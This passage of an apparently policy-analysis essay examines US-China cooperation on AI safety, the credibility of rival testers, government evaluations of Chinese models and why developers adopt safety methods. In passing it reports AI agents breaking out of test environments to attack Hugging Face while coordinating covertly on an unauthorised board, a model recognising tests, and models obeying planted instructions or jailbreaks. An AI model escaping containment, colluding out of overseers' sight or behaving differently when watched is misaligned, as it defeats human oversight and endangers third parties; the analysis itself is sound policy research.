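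If Ding is right, alignment methods will be harder to share than they look. A paper can usually explain the idea behind a method, just as an outline could for the early locks. But applying the idea to a commercial model takes practical knowledge, and the idea alone may achieve little, as Wen and colleagues found when they tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4. To pass on that knowledge, the leader's engineers might have to work with the rival's on an advanced model, which is what both governments would most want to protect.

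### American and Chinese nuclear scientists

Trust between scientists can take decades to build, as it did between American and Chinese scientists. Siegfried Hecker, another former director of Los Alamos, tells part of that history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to help China build a nuclear bomb, but the Soviet Union stopped helping when the two countries fell out late in the decade. China continued alone and tested a fission bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Hecker thinks the Chinese programme would probably have done less well if it had continued to depend on the Soviet Union. Refusing to help a capable rival may therefore do little more than encourage it to become self-reliant.

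China's contact with the United States resumed after President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Between then and 1977, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction. In July 1978 Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, received a Chinese delegation of twelve, interested mainly in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. The laboratory briefed another delegation on solar and geothermal energy in June 1979 and took care to keep it away from classified work.

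At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, Agnew talked about his interest in defence science with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew visited China in 1980 as a private citizen, and when his hosts invited him back, he accepted on condition that he could see the Lop Nur nuclear test site. He was the first Westerner to see it. He walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and brought home rock samples, which Los Alamos wanted because the ground affects the seismic signals from a test. The former officials who defend today's AI talks have this kind of insight in mind.

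Hecker believes cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear state. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. By working with the United States, it developed a modern system for regulating nuclear power and improved the security of its nuclear materials. He rejects the common American view that China built its weapons programme mainly through imitation and theft, which he says underestimates China's ability to innovate.

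A sceptic could use the same history to argue against sharing. China is now building as much nuclear reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined, and its weapons programme is approaching American and Russian levels, while the United States is struggling to keep its lead in nuclear power. Hecker, who spent much of his career in the weapons laboratories, describes his account as one observer's perspective. The account can't show how China would have behaved without the contact, since Beijing may have had its own reasons to join the agency and the treaty.

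RAND attributes the American failure to share locks with China partly to a lack of earlier engagement. Yet weapons scientists from the two countries had met by 1979, and Agnew later toured China's test site. The two sides may have lacked the sustained joint work that Ding thinks complex technologies require, for which visits and conference dinners are a poor substitute. AI researchers who meet at conferences are probably at a similar stage.

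### Which kinds of cooperation carry the least risk

American and Chinese AI researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. A good deal of safety knowledge therefore reaches China without any government deciding to share it. A leader's willingness to share matters most for work that firms and governments have not published.

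Bucknall and colleagues examined four dangers in cooperating with a rival on such work:

- It might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than the leader.
- It might reveal sensitive information about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's power grid.
- It might give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

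They then considered how far each danger applies to four areas of technical work on AI safety. The table summarises their conclusions.

| Area | What it includes | Main worry | Difficulty of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to check claims about models, data and computing power | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a hidden backdoor could let a state fake compliance | Lower |
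| Protocols | Written procedures, safety frameworks, definitions of an incident | States may bend standards to their own advantage | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared software and computing power for safety research | The same tools and chips can serve other research or harmful projects | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Tests for help with weapons may reveal secrets | Higher |

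Verification mechanisms scored well partly because both sides can limit a check to facts they already know. To prevent backdoors in the verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying people who find flaws. Protocols mostly contain widely known information, so a rival learns little from helping to draft them. A rival can still shape protocols in its own favor, as Chinese companies did with some telecommunications standards, though Bucknall and colleagues regard this as an exception.

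The difficulty varies within each area. Sharing high-level testing software such as Inspect reveals no sensitive national information, and anyone can already download it. Sharing powerful computers would be riskier, because a partner could use them to build something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues say that the higher-risk areas can still be worth pursuing.

They rated only the risks and did not try to measure how much safety each area would bring, which is the other half of the sharing condition. An agreed definition of an incident might not harm the leader at all but prevent very few accidents, while a good method for stopping models from deceiving their users might be worth far more, even after subtracting the leader's loss. All the institutions involved are also Western, and Chinese researchers might see different dangers, such as American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

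Neither of the two lower-risk areas includes alignment methods. Bucknall and colleagues do discuss a leader giving away a method, such as a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. They think a state could share it if it reduced the overall risk to the world and revealed nothing sensitive about business or national security. This resembles the sharing condition, except that a self-interested leader would count only the reduction in its own risk.

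RAND is more cautious. It advised the United States that it may be safer to avoid any technical cooperation with China and to concentrate on risk-management protocols and incident reporting. It also considers two other topics suitable: "red lines", meaning agreed signs that a system's abilities or behaviour call for more concern, and practical lessons on how to run a safety institute. The two analyses agree on protocols but differ on technical work such as verification, because they disagree about whether the two countries could limit such a project to information both already have.

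RAND thinks the United States might gain more from China on these subjects than on technical safety, where it considers America clearly ahead. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to design such a system. This is consistent with Colville's finding that China has no general rule requiring firms to disclose incidents to the public, because firms can report to a regulator alone.

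Incident reports are worth exchanging because a leading state can't produce its rival's reports itself. Sharing them also tends to give a rival less capability than sharing methods does, though a detailed account of how AI agents broke out of a test environment could help someone who wanted their own agents to do the same. A government could leave out those details and still warn others which safeguard had failed.

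RAND also recommends starting with modest subjects because officials and experts who already know each other can cooperate more quickly after a crisis. But if Ding is right about complex technologies, meetings that avoid all technical matters will not prepare engineers to exchange technical methods. Washington might follow RAND's safer advice for years and still lack the working relationships it needs.

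### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official contact on AI between the United States and China has been cautious. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety.

Those talks began in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led them. Running the talks through trade officials makes it easier to exchange a concession in one field for help in another, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also delay work on safety.

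The presidents announced the arrangement at their summit in Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. It said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement gave the date as "in November 2026".

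Shortly before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This would be the closest the two governments had come to sharing safety knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for cooperation, but the risk depends on what the governments exchange. A description of how a regulator organises tests is nearly a protocol, and is far less sensitive than the questions that reveal whether a model can help to make a weapon.

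Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not include an exchange of testing methods.

The military understanding also lacks detail. It appeared in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. On the day of the summit, the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to the Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*,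 from Veja.

The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or whether either side brought testing methods to it.

The incident channel easily meets the sharing condition. An alert passes on very little capability, so L is close to zero. If it lowers the chance of a serious accident by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is still worth 1 in the earlier example. But an alert helps only if a government sends it in time. China's early secrecy about SARS shows that a government may hesitate to admit a problem, even when the warning would give away little technology.

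Sharing safety methods is harder to justify while the leader believes that its lead protects it. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. On that view, anything that narrows the gap makes the United States less safe as well as less competitive, so L is larger for every method. In the week of the summit, Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips and restricted Chinese firms' ability to rent computing power abroad.

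China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. American and Chinese researchers might need to share such tools to compare how well their safeguards against hacking work, and could then need permission from Beijing as well as Washington.

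## Whether others will believe the leader's findings

A government that receives a safety report from a rival's laboratory still has to decide whether the report is true. How hard that is depends mostly on whether the government can check the findings itself.

Someone who doubts an alignment method or an evaluation method can try it. A developer in Hangzhou can download Anthropic's Petri program, read the code and run it on its own model, whatever it thinks of Anthropic. Evaluation results about closed models are harder for outsiders to check. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its computer-use test on Astra, for example, because the firm keeps both the test and the model's weights private. Anyone with enough chips can repeat a result about an open-weight model, provided the tester has published the questions.

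Others can check even a leader's methods only up to a point. A ministry without machine-learning staff can't rerun tests itself, so it has to choose an expert to trust. A rerun also confirms only that the test gives the reported score. A model may behave well because it has recognised the test, as Astra had begun to do, so a sceptic can reproduce a good result and still doubt that the model is safe.

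### What a suspect messenger costs

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a warning is right:

P(unsafe | warning) = P(warning | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(warning)

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a model is unsafe. Out of 100 such models, 30 would be unsafe. A tester that flags 90% of unsafe models would flag 27 of those 30. If it also flags 10% of safe models, it would raise 7 false alarms among the other 70. So 27 of its 34 warnings would be right, and a warning raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 0.3 to 0.79.

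Now suppose the government believes that this tester flags 60% of safe models, perhaps because the tester gains when a rival's product looks dangerous. That makes 42 false alarms, so only 27 of 69 warnings are right, and a warning raises the probability that a model is unsafe to 0.39. A government that would block a model only if it was more likely than not to be unsafe would act on the first warning and ignore the second.

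The calculation uses how often the listener thinks the tester raises false alarms, not how honest the tester actually is, so a scrupulous tester with a bad reputation gets 0.39. A listener who thinks the two pictures are equally likely ends up at 0.52.

Reassurance loses value in the same way. Suppose outsiders think a firm that sells a model would admit to a problem in 30% of unsafe models and wrongly report one in 1% of safe models. A clean result from the firm lowers the probability that its model is unsafe only from 0.30 to 0.23, whereas a clean result from the reliable tester would lower it to about 0.05. Outsiders have good reason to believe findings that hurt the firm, however. If it announces that its own model is unsafe, the probability rises to 0.93, because it would rarely report a problem in a safe model.

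### How Beijing heard the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the world to slow AI development, which he wrote would require China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Chinese readers therefore received a safety warning and a plan for holding China back in the same document, from a firm that competes with Chinese developers.

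In reply, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

Before the essay appeared, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology, The Korea Times reports. In July Xi Jinping said people must always control AI, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that if Washington wants to cooperate on safety while restricting computing power, Beijing's obvious question is what that cooperation would look like.

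Distrust of the source probably doesn't fully explain the reaction, because Washington turned Amodei down too. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Both governments had reasons to reject a slowdown even if they fully believed the warnings.

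Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Around the same time, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk that obliquely criticised American laboratories as hypocritical.

The two sides also start from different estimates of the danger. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that American firms think AI systems may soon improve themselves faster than people can follow. Chinese firms are also working on self-improving AI, but they expect it to take much longer because they have less computing power. By Bayes' rule, if a listener puts the probability of danger at 0.05 instead of 0.3, the reliable tester's warning raises it to only 0.32, and the suspect tester's to 0.07. Better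 relations would make the suspect tester's warning more convincing, but they would not raise the 0.32.

Chinese officials do accept some American findings. Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and a senior official at China's internet regulator cited such break-outs when he warned of "extreme loss of control". The head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led attacks now threatened critical infrastructure, pointing to the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. In each case the evidence came largely from American firms reporting on their own systems, and by Bayes' rule a rival should believe such reports. But Beijing might have had other reasons to accept them. American failures make good material for Chinese state media, and a firm that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model.

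American officials distrust Chinese assurances just as much. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and other members of Congress concluded in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, even a clean result from an American test wouldn't prove a Chinese model safe. Often there is no Chinese result to assess, since only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release in the year Concordia AI studied.

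### The charge that warnings are good for business

Suspicion of the American firms is common in the West too. In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI reportedly also backs a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Kristy Loke told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for a call to slow down, when cheaper Chinese models were undercutting both firms. Max von Thun said the firms' competitive advantages are thin, just as they want the public to invest in them.

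Some evidence suggests that the firms' warnings are sincere. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, long before OpenAI had a product to protect. The firms have also proposed limits on themselves. But a general slowdown would keep the leaders ahead, so a sceptic can still see self-interest in proposing one. A leader who wants people abroad to believe a warning should publish the evidence separately from any proposal to restrict competitors.

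### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested Chinese models repeatedly since 2025. Its first large comparison tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

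Anyone who uses DeepSeek, including Chinese companies, could act on this safety knowledge. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved that "American AI dominates". CAISI also found that DeepSeek repeated far more misleading Chinese government narratives than the American models did, but MeriTalk noted that the American group left out xAI's Grok, which other researchers had found producing misinformation.

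CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the American leaders. The April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the difficulty with such results most clearly. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The table gives some of the scores as percentages of tasks solved.

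| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |

DeepSeek does well on the public tests and badly on the ones that outsiders can't rerun. One explanation is that models learn the answers to public questions. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares benchmarks to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on. But a suspicious reader in Beijing could object that PortBench, one of the private tests, was written by an American agency and nobody else can see it. Keeping questions secret makes them harder to train on but also harder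 to check.

Several details make CAISI's findings more believable. It says it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. A hacking test with challenges from a university's platform also showed a large gap, with GPT-5.5 scoring 71% and DeepSeek 32%. And CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that would be unwelcome to anyone promoting American models.

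CAISI's chart suggested a widening gap between American and Chinese AI models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* was unconvinced and said the centre probably has a political agenda. An independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap, though it also put the American models ahead.

The centre's mandate is unlikely to reassure anyone abroad. The renamed centre assesses "adversary" systems and helps to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Even if its measurements are accurate, they may do little to persuade foreign governments.

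On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, meaning training their models on the answers of American ones. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation was common practice everywhere, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* criticized the agencies for giving no evidence. These agencies are also among those most likely to learn of a serious AI threat first, and each accusation that Beijing considers commercially motivated makes their next warning easier to dismiss.

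### Why Europe and China built their own GPS

The American military built and runs GPS, which Anomaly uses as an example of a good that one country can supply for everyone. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to open GPS to civilians. The system reached full operation in 1995, and users pay only for a receiver.

Nobody doubted that GPS worked, because anyone can compare a receiver's reading with a map. Other governments worried about what its owner might do next. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so positions could be wrong by about 100 metres. It stopped that month but kept the ability to deny the signal to a region in a crisis.

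The European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999, and European governments approved it in 2002 over American objections. The governments wanted a civilian-controlled system that no foreign military could cut off, and they wanted the business for European industry. Galileo began initial services in December 2016, about eight years late, and had cost more than €10 billion by then.

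China launched the first satellites of its BeiDou navigation system in 2000, served the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and covered the world from 2020. The press has estimated the cost at around $10 billion. A retired Chinese colonel later told the South China Morning Post that one reason for building it was that the army lost track of two missiles during tests near Taiwan in 1996 and suspected that the Americans had interfered with GPS. His story is unconfirmed, but such a suspicion would be reason enough for an army to want its own system.

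Satellite navigation turned out to be a better-shot good, meaning that duplicate systems added something. Under a strict best-shot rule, the roughly $20 billion spent on them would have added nothing to what the world already had. But phones now combine signals from several systems, which helps among tall buildings, and when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users didn't notice because their phones fell back on GPS.

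In AI safety, the same worry applies to anything followers need continually, such as refitted methods or access to the agents that refit them. Governments that depend on a foreign provider for these may well decide to pay for their own. Duplication would at least cost much less than it did in space. The Alignment Project's entire £27 million is well under 1% of what Galileo cost.

### Why regulators stopped deferring to the Americans

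Aircraft certification is a closer parallel to AI evaluation results. A regulator in one country examines an aircraft, and regulators elsewhere largely accept its finding. For decades, many of them relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge Boeing's aircraft, but they stopped doing so, at least for a time, after the 737 MAX crashes.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia, killing 189 people |
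| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft, while the FAA tells other regulators that it is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Britain, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and others ground it or close their airspace to it |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, and the United States follows hours later |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA clears a modified version to fly |
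| January 2021 | Canada and the European Union clear it after reviews of their own |
| December 2021 | China's regulator sets its conditions for a return |
| January 2023 | A Chinese airline resumes passenger flights with the aircraft |

In both crashes, new flight-control software had pushed the nose down repeatedly in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Regulators abroad had been trusting the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

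Evidence that Boeing didn't control helped settle the matter in March 2019. Canada's transport minister cited satellite tracking data that showed similarities between the two flights, and the FAA cited new data when it reversed its position the same day.

Afterwards the European regulator sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft before clearing it. The FAA also invited experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, to join a review alongside NASA. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had never assessed the new software as a complete system, partly because it received Boeing's information in fragments. The FAA had just lost its credibility, and letting rivals examine its work and publish their criticism was probably a better way to regain trust than offering another assurance.

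China took about a year longer than Europe to approve the aircraft. Relations between Beijing and Washington were bad by then, so technical doubts may not explain the whole delay.

The foreign regulators could act because they had engineers who understood aircraft and the power to close their airspace. Few governments have staff who could judge an advanced AI model, and keeping a model out of a country is harder than keeping out an airliner. If a leading laboratory's safety claims were false, most governments would have no independent assessment to rely on.

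### Open code and open models

The easiest way for a leader to make its findings more believable is to publish the test. CAISI ran its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 with a standard agent from Inspect, the British toolkit, and published its settings and budgets, so anyone who disputes the result can use the same software. This removes most arguments about how the tester ran the test, but it doesn't help when the test questions are private.

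A tester could partly solve that problem by publishing, before the test, a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After retiring the test, it would release the questions so outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed them to suit the result. At present, readers have only CAISI's word that it fixed its benchmarks in advance.

Releasing a model's weights goes further, because it lets outsiders repeat the tests on the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that some of its own safety research needs this kind of access, but also that developers can't withdraw weights once they are released. The more dangerous a model is, the more outsiders need to check claims about it, but the riskier it is to release.

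Chinese developers release weights more often than the American leaders do, so Americans can usually check claims about Chinese models, but Chinese researchers usually can't check claims about American ones. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Moonshot's new model with American models whose system-level safeguards had been switched off to measure the most they could do. After Moonshot released the weights, anyone with enough computing power could rerun Kimi K3's half of the comparison, but not the American half, because those versions of the American models are never released to the public.

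### Several testers instead of one

The Kimi K3 exercise is also the best recent example of a joint test. UK AISI and CAISI published the results a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. On a public test of exploiting software flaws, it scored 32%, ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 24%. The institutes called the results preliminary, and their overall score for Kimi K3 came from that one test of 41 tasks.

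The exercise showed that two governments can agree on a result quickly. It is less clear how far that result would persuade Beijing, because the testers are close allies. In the earlier example, a suspect tester's warning raised the probability only to 0.39. A second warning from a tester that is equally suspect but independent of the first would raise it to 0.49. The increase would be smaller, possibly zero, if the second tester shared the first one's motives or copied its methods.

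A tester with the opposite bias is far more useful. Suppose an institute in the model's home country is reluctant to embarrass a national champion, so it flags only 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. If it also gives a warning, the probability that the model is unsafe rises from 0.39 to 0.84. Warnings from five more independent testers of the first kind would raise it slightly less.

The membership of testing groups therefore matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings national institutes together, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared evaluation practice, according to UK AISI. China was not among its ten founding members. The network can help its members trust one another's results, but it lacks a Chinese institute, whose agreement would carry the most weight in Beijing. American officials would also learn more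 from a Chinese institute's criticism of a Chinese model.

### Outside evaluators inside firms

Outsiders can check a firm's claims about unreleased models only if the firm gives them access. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that third-party evaluators work inside the leading laboratories, and he committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

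The pledges are too recent to have shown much, but an earlier case gives some idea of what access can achieve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI might have published the same numbers itself, but readers have more reason to believe them from an organisation that doesn't sell the model. METR still depended on OpenAI for access, however.

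Boeing employees checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and evaluators who work inside a laboratory for years, on terms the laboratory can change, may become similarly dependent on the company they are checking. A pledge is therefore worth more if somebody other than the firm pays the evaluators, if they can see internal models as well as finished ones, and if they can publish without the firm's permission. It would also help if the firm had to explain publicly why it removed an evaluator.

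None of this removes distrust based on nationality. An American evaluator in an American laboratory may satisfy American customers and British regulators, but Chinese officials who see the laboratories as tools for containing China will probably see the evaluator the same way. An evaluator from a country that both sides trust would be more convincing, but the firm would then have to show a foreigner the systems that it and its government most want to protect.

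## What other developers do with the knowledge

A safety method published by a leader, even one that everybody believes, doesn't help a developer that doesn't use it. Discovery can be a best-shot good, but protection is more like a weakest-link good, because one careless developer can harm people everywhere. Discovery leads to protection through adoption, which is a developer's use of a known safety method.

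### A rule that combines discovery and use

Let K be the best safety knowledge available, which under the best-shot rule is the largest of Hirshleifer's xᵢ. Let aᵢ be the share of known methods that developer i applies. Then

protection = min (aᵢ × K),

where the minimum covers every developer whose models are powerful enough to do serious harm.

Suppose K is 60 and three developers apply 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of what is known. The table shows how far each gets and what happens when something changes.

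| Change | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 48 | 18 | 18 |
| Knowledge rises to 90 | 81 | 72 | 27 | 27 |
| C's share rises to 0.6 | 54 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Both | 81 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| A applies everything | 60 | 48 | 18 | 18 |

Increasing knowledge by half raises protection from 18 to 27. If instead the developer that applies the least uses twice as much of the existing knowledge, protection rises to 36. Extra care by the most careful developer doesn't raise protection. Adding a fourth developer that applied only a tenth of what is known would cut protection from 18 to 6.

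Poor adoption also weakens the leader's reason to do the research. In an earlier example, a leader gained 10 from each unit of research and stopped at 10 units. If it gains only through the protection that everyone shares, and the laggard applies 30% of what is known, each unit is worth 3 to the leader and it stops at 3 units. A real leader also benefits from making its own models safer, so it would stop between 3 and 10 units.

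The weakest-link rule fits misuse best. Criminals who want help with hacking can look for the least protected model that is good enough, so the safeguards on other models hardly matter. But any developer's systems can cause an accident, so accident risks add up. Suppose a developer at level 0 has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and this chance falls steadily to zero at level 100. The three developers have chances of 4.6%, 5.2% and 8.2%, and the chance of at least one accident is about 17%. Raising knowledge to 90 cuts that to about 12%, while raising the laggard's share to 0.6 cuts it only to about 15%. New knowledge reduces the risk of accidents more because it improves all three developers, while persuading the laggard reduces misuse more.

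### Why developers leave free methods unused

Using a safety method costs money even if the paper describing it is free. Suppose a developer would have to spend another $8 million on computing power and release its model a month late, losing $20 million in sales. If the method cuts the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and an accident would cost the developer $500 million, the method is worth $10 million to the developer. That is less than the $28 million it would cost, so the developer doesn't use it. If the accident would also cost other people $5 billion, the method would have been worth $100 million to them.

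*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives this as one of several reasons why firms probably spend too little on reducing large-scale risks. Another is competition, since money spent on safety can't be spent on getting ahead. Progress on safety is also harder to see than progress on capabilities. Customers quickly notice that a new model writes better code, but they can't easily tell that it has become less likely to deceive them.

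A safety method can also drive users away if it makes a model refuse more requests or do some tasks worse. Mistral-7B, for example, got worse at mathematics when researchers steered it towards safe alternatives. Fitting a method to a model also takes skilled people, whom some developers haven't hired. Chen and colleagues' AI agents could remove much of that obstacle, since they refitted known methods for about $1,000 each time, not counting chips. But a developer would still have to want the result enough to accept a slower release.

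Even after a developer adopts safety methods, other people can sometimes remove them. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and Guest and colleagues cite work showing that hundreds of dollars and consumer computers are enough to remove most of the safety features that developers add to language models. At least seven Chinese developers now release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American analysis of the threat that Chinese AI poses to national security. Most users of such a model will leave its safeguards alone, so the developer's work still prevents accidents. It does much less against a criminal, who can remove nearly all of the protections against misuse from their own copy.

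However, if a developer uses safety knowledge to test its model, finds it dangerous and keeps the weights closed, no user can undo that decision.

Open models also follow closed ones quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trailed by about four months, close to Mozilla's estimate in September, although CAISI put one of the best Chinese open models eight months behind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes how the open model GLM-5.2 drew attention in June for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on their own. In the example above, suppose A and B are closed developers and C is an open one whose models are four months behind. For any new dangerous ability, protection is 48 for the first four months, while only A and B have the ability, and then drops to 18.

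The least protected AI systems may be specialised tools rather than general-purpose models. Several firms strengthened the safeguards on new general-purpose models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices to make biological weapons. Yet only 3% of 375 AI tools built for biology had any safeguards, according to BISI's summary of the expert *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of those tools are probably too weak or too specialised to matter, but the figure shows how far safeguards can be from reaching everyone.

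### How much developers apply

Nobody measures aᵢ directly. The closest evidence is what developers publish about their own testing, but it is only a rough guide, because a developer can test in private or publish a bad result and do nothing about it.

Five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results in a year, by Concordia AI's count in The Korea Times, while SemiAnalysis found such results for only 31 of 857 models. The figures are compatible because Concordia counted a developer if it reported results even once, while SemiAnalysis counted every model since 2021, including many that were small or old. The Indian Express reports that only nine of the 857 models had results at or before launch, and that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for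 American developers.

Tests of how models behave give more direct evidence of whether developers use safety knowledge. In December 2025, Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that its testers got dangerous instructions out of an Alibaba chatbot with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. This was an informal test by a publication critical of Beijing, but CAISI's much larger comparison also found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, found that most of the Chinese coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

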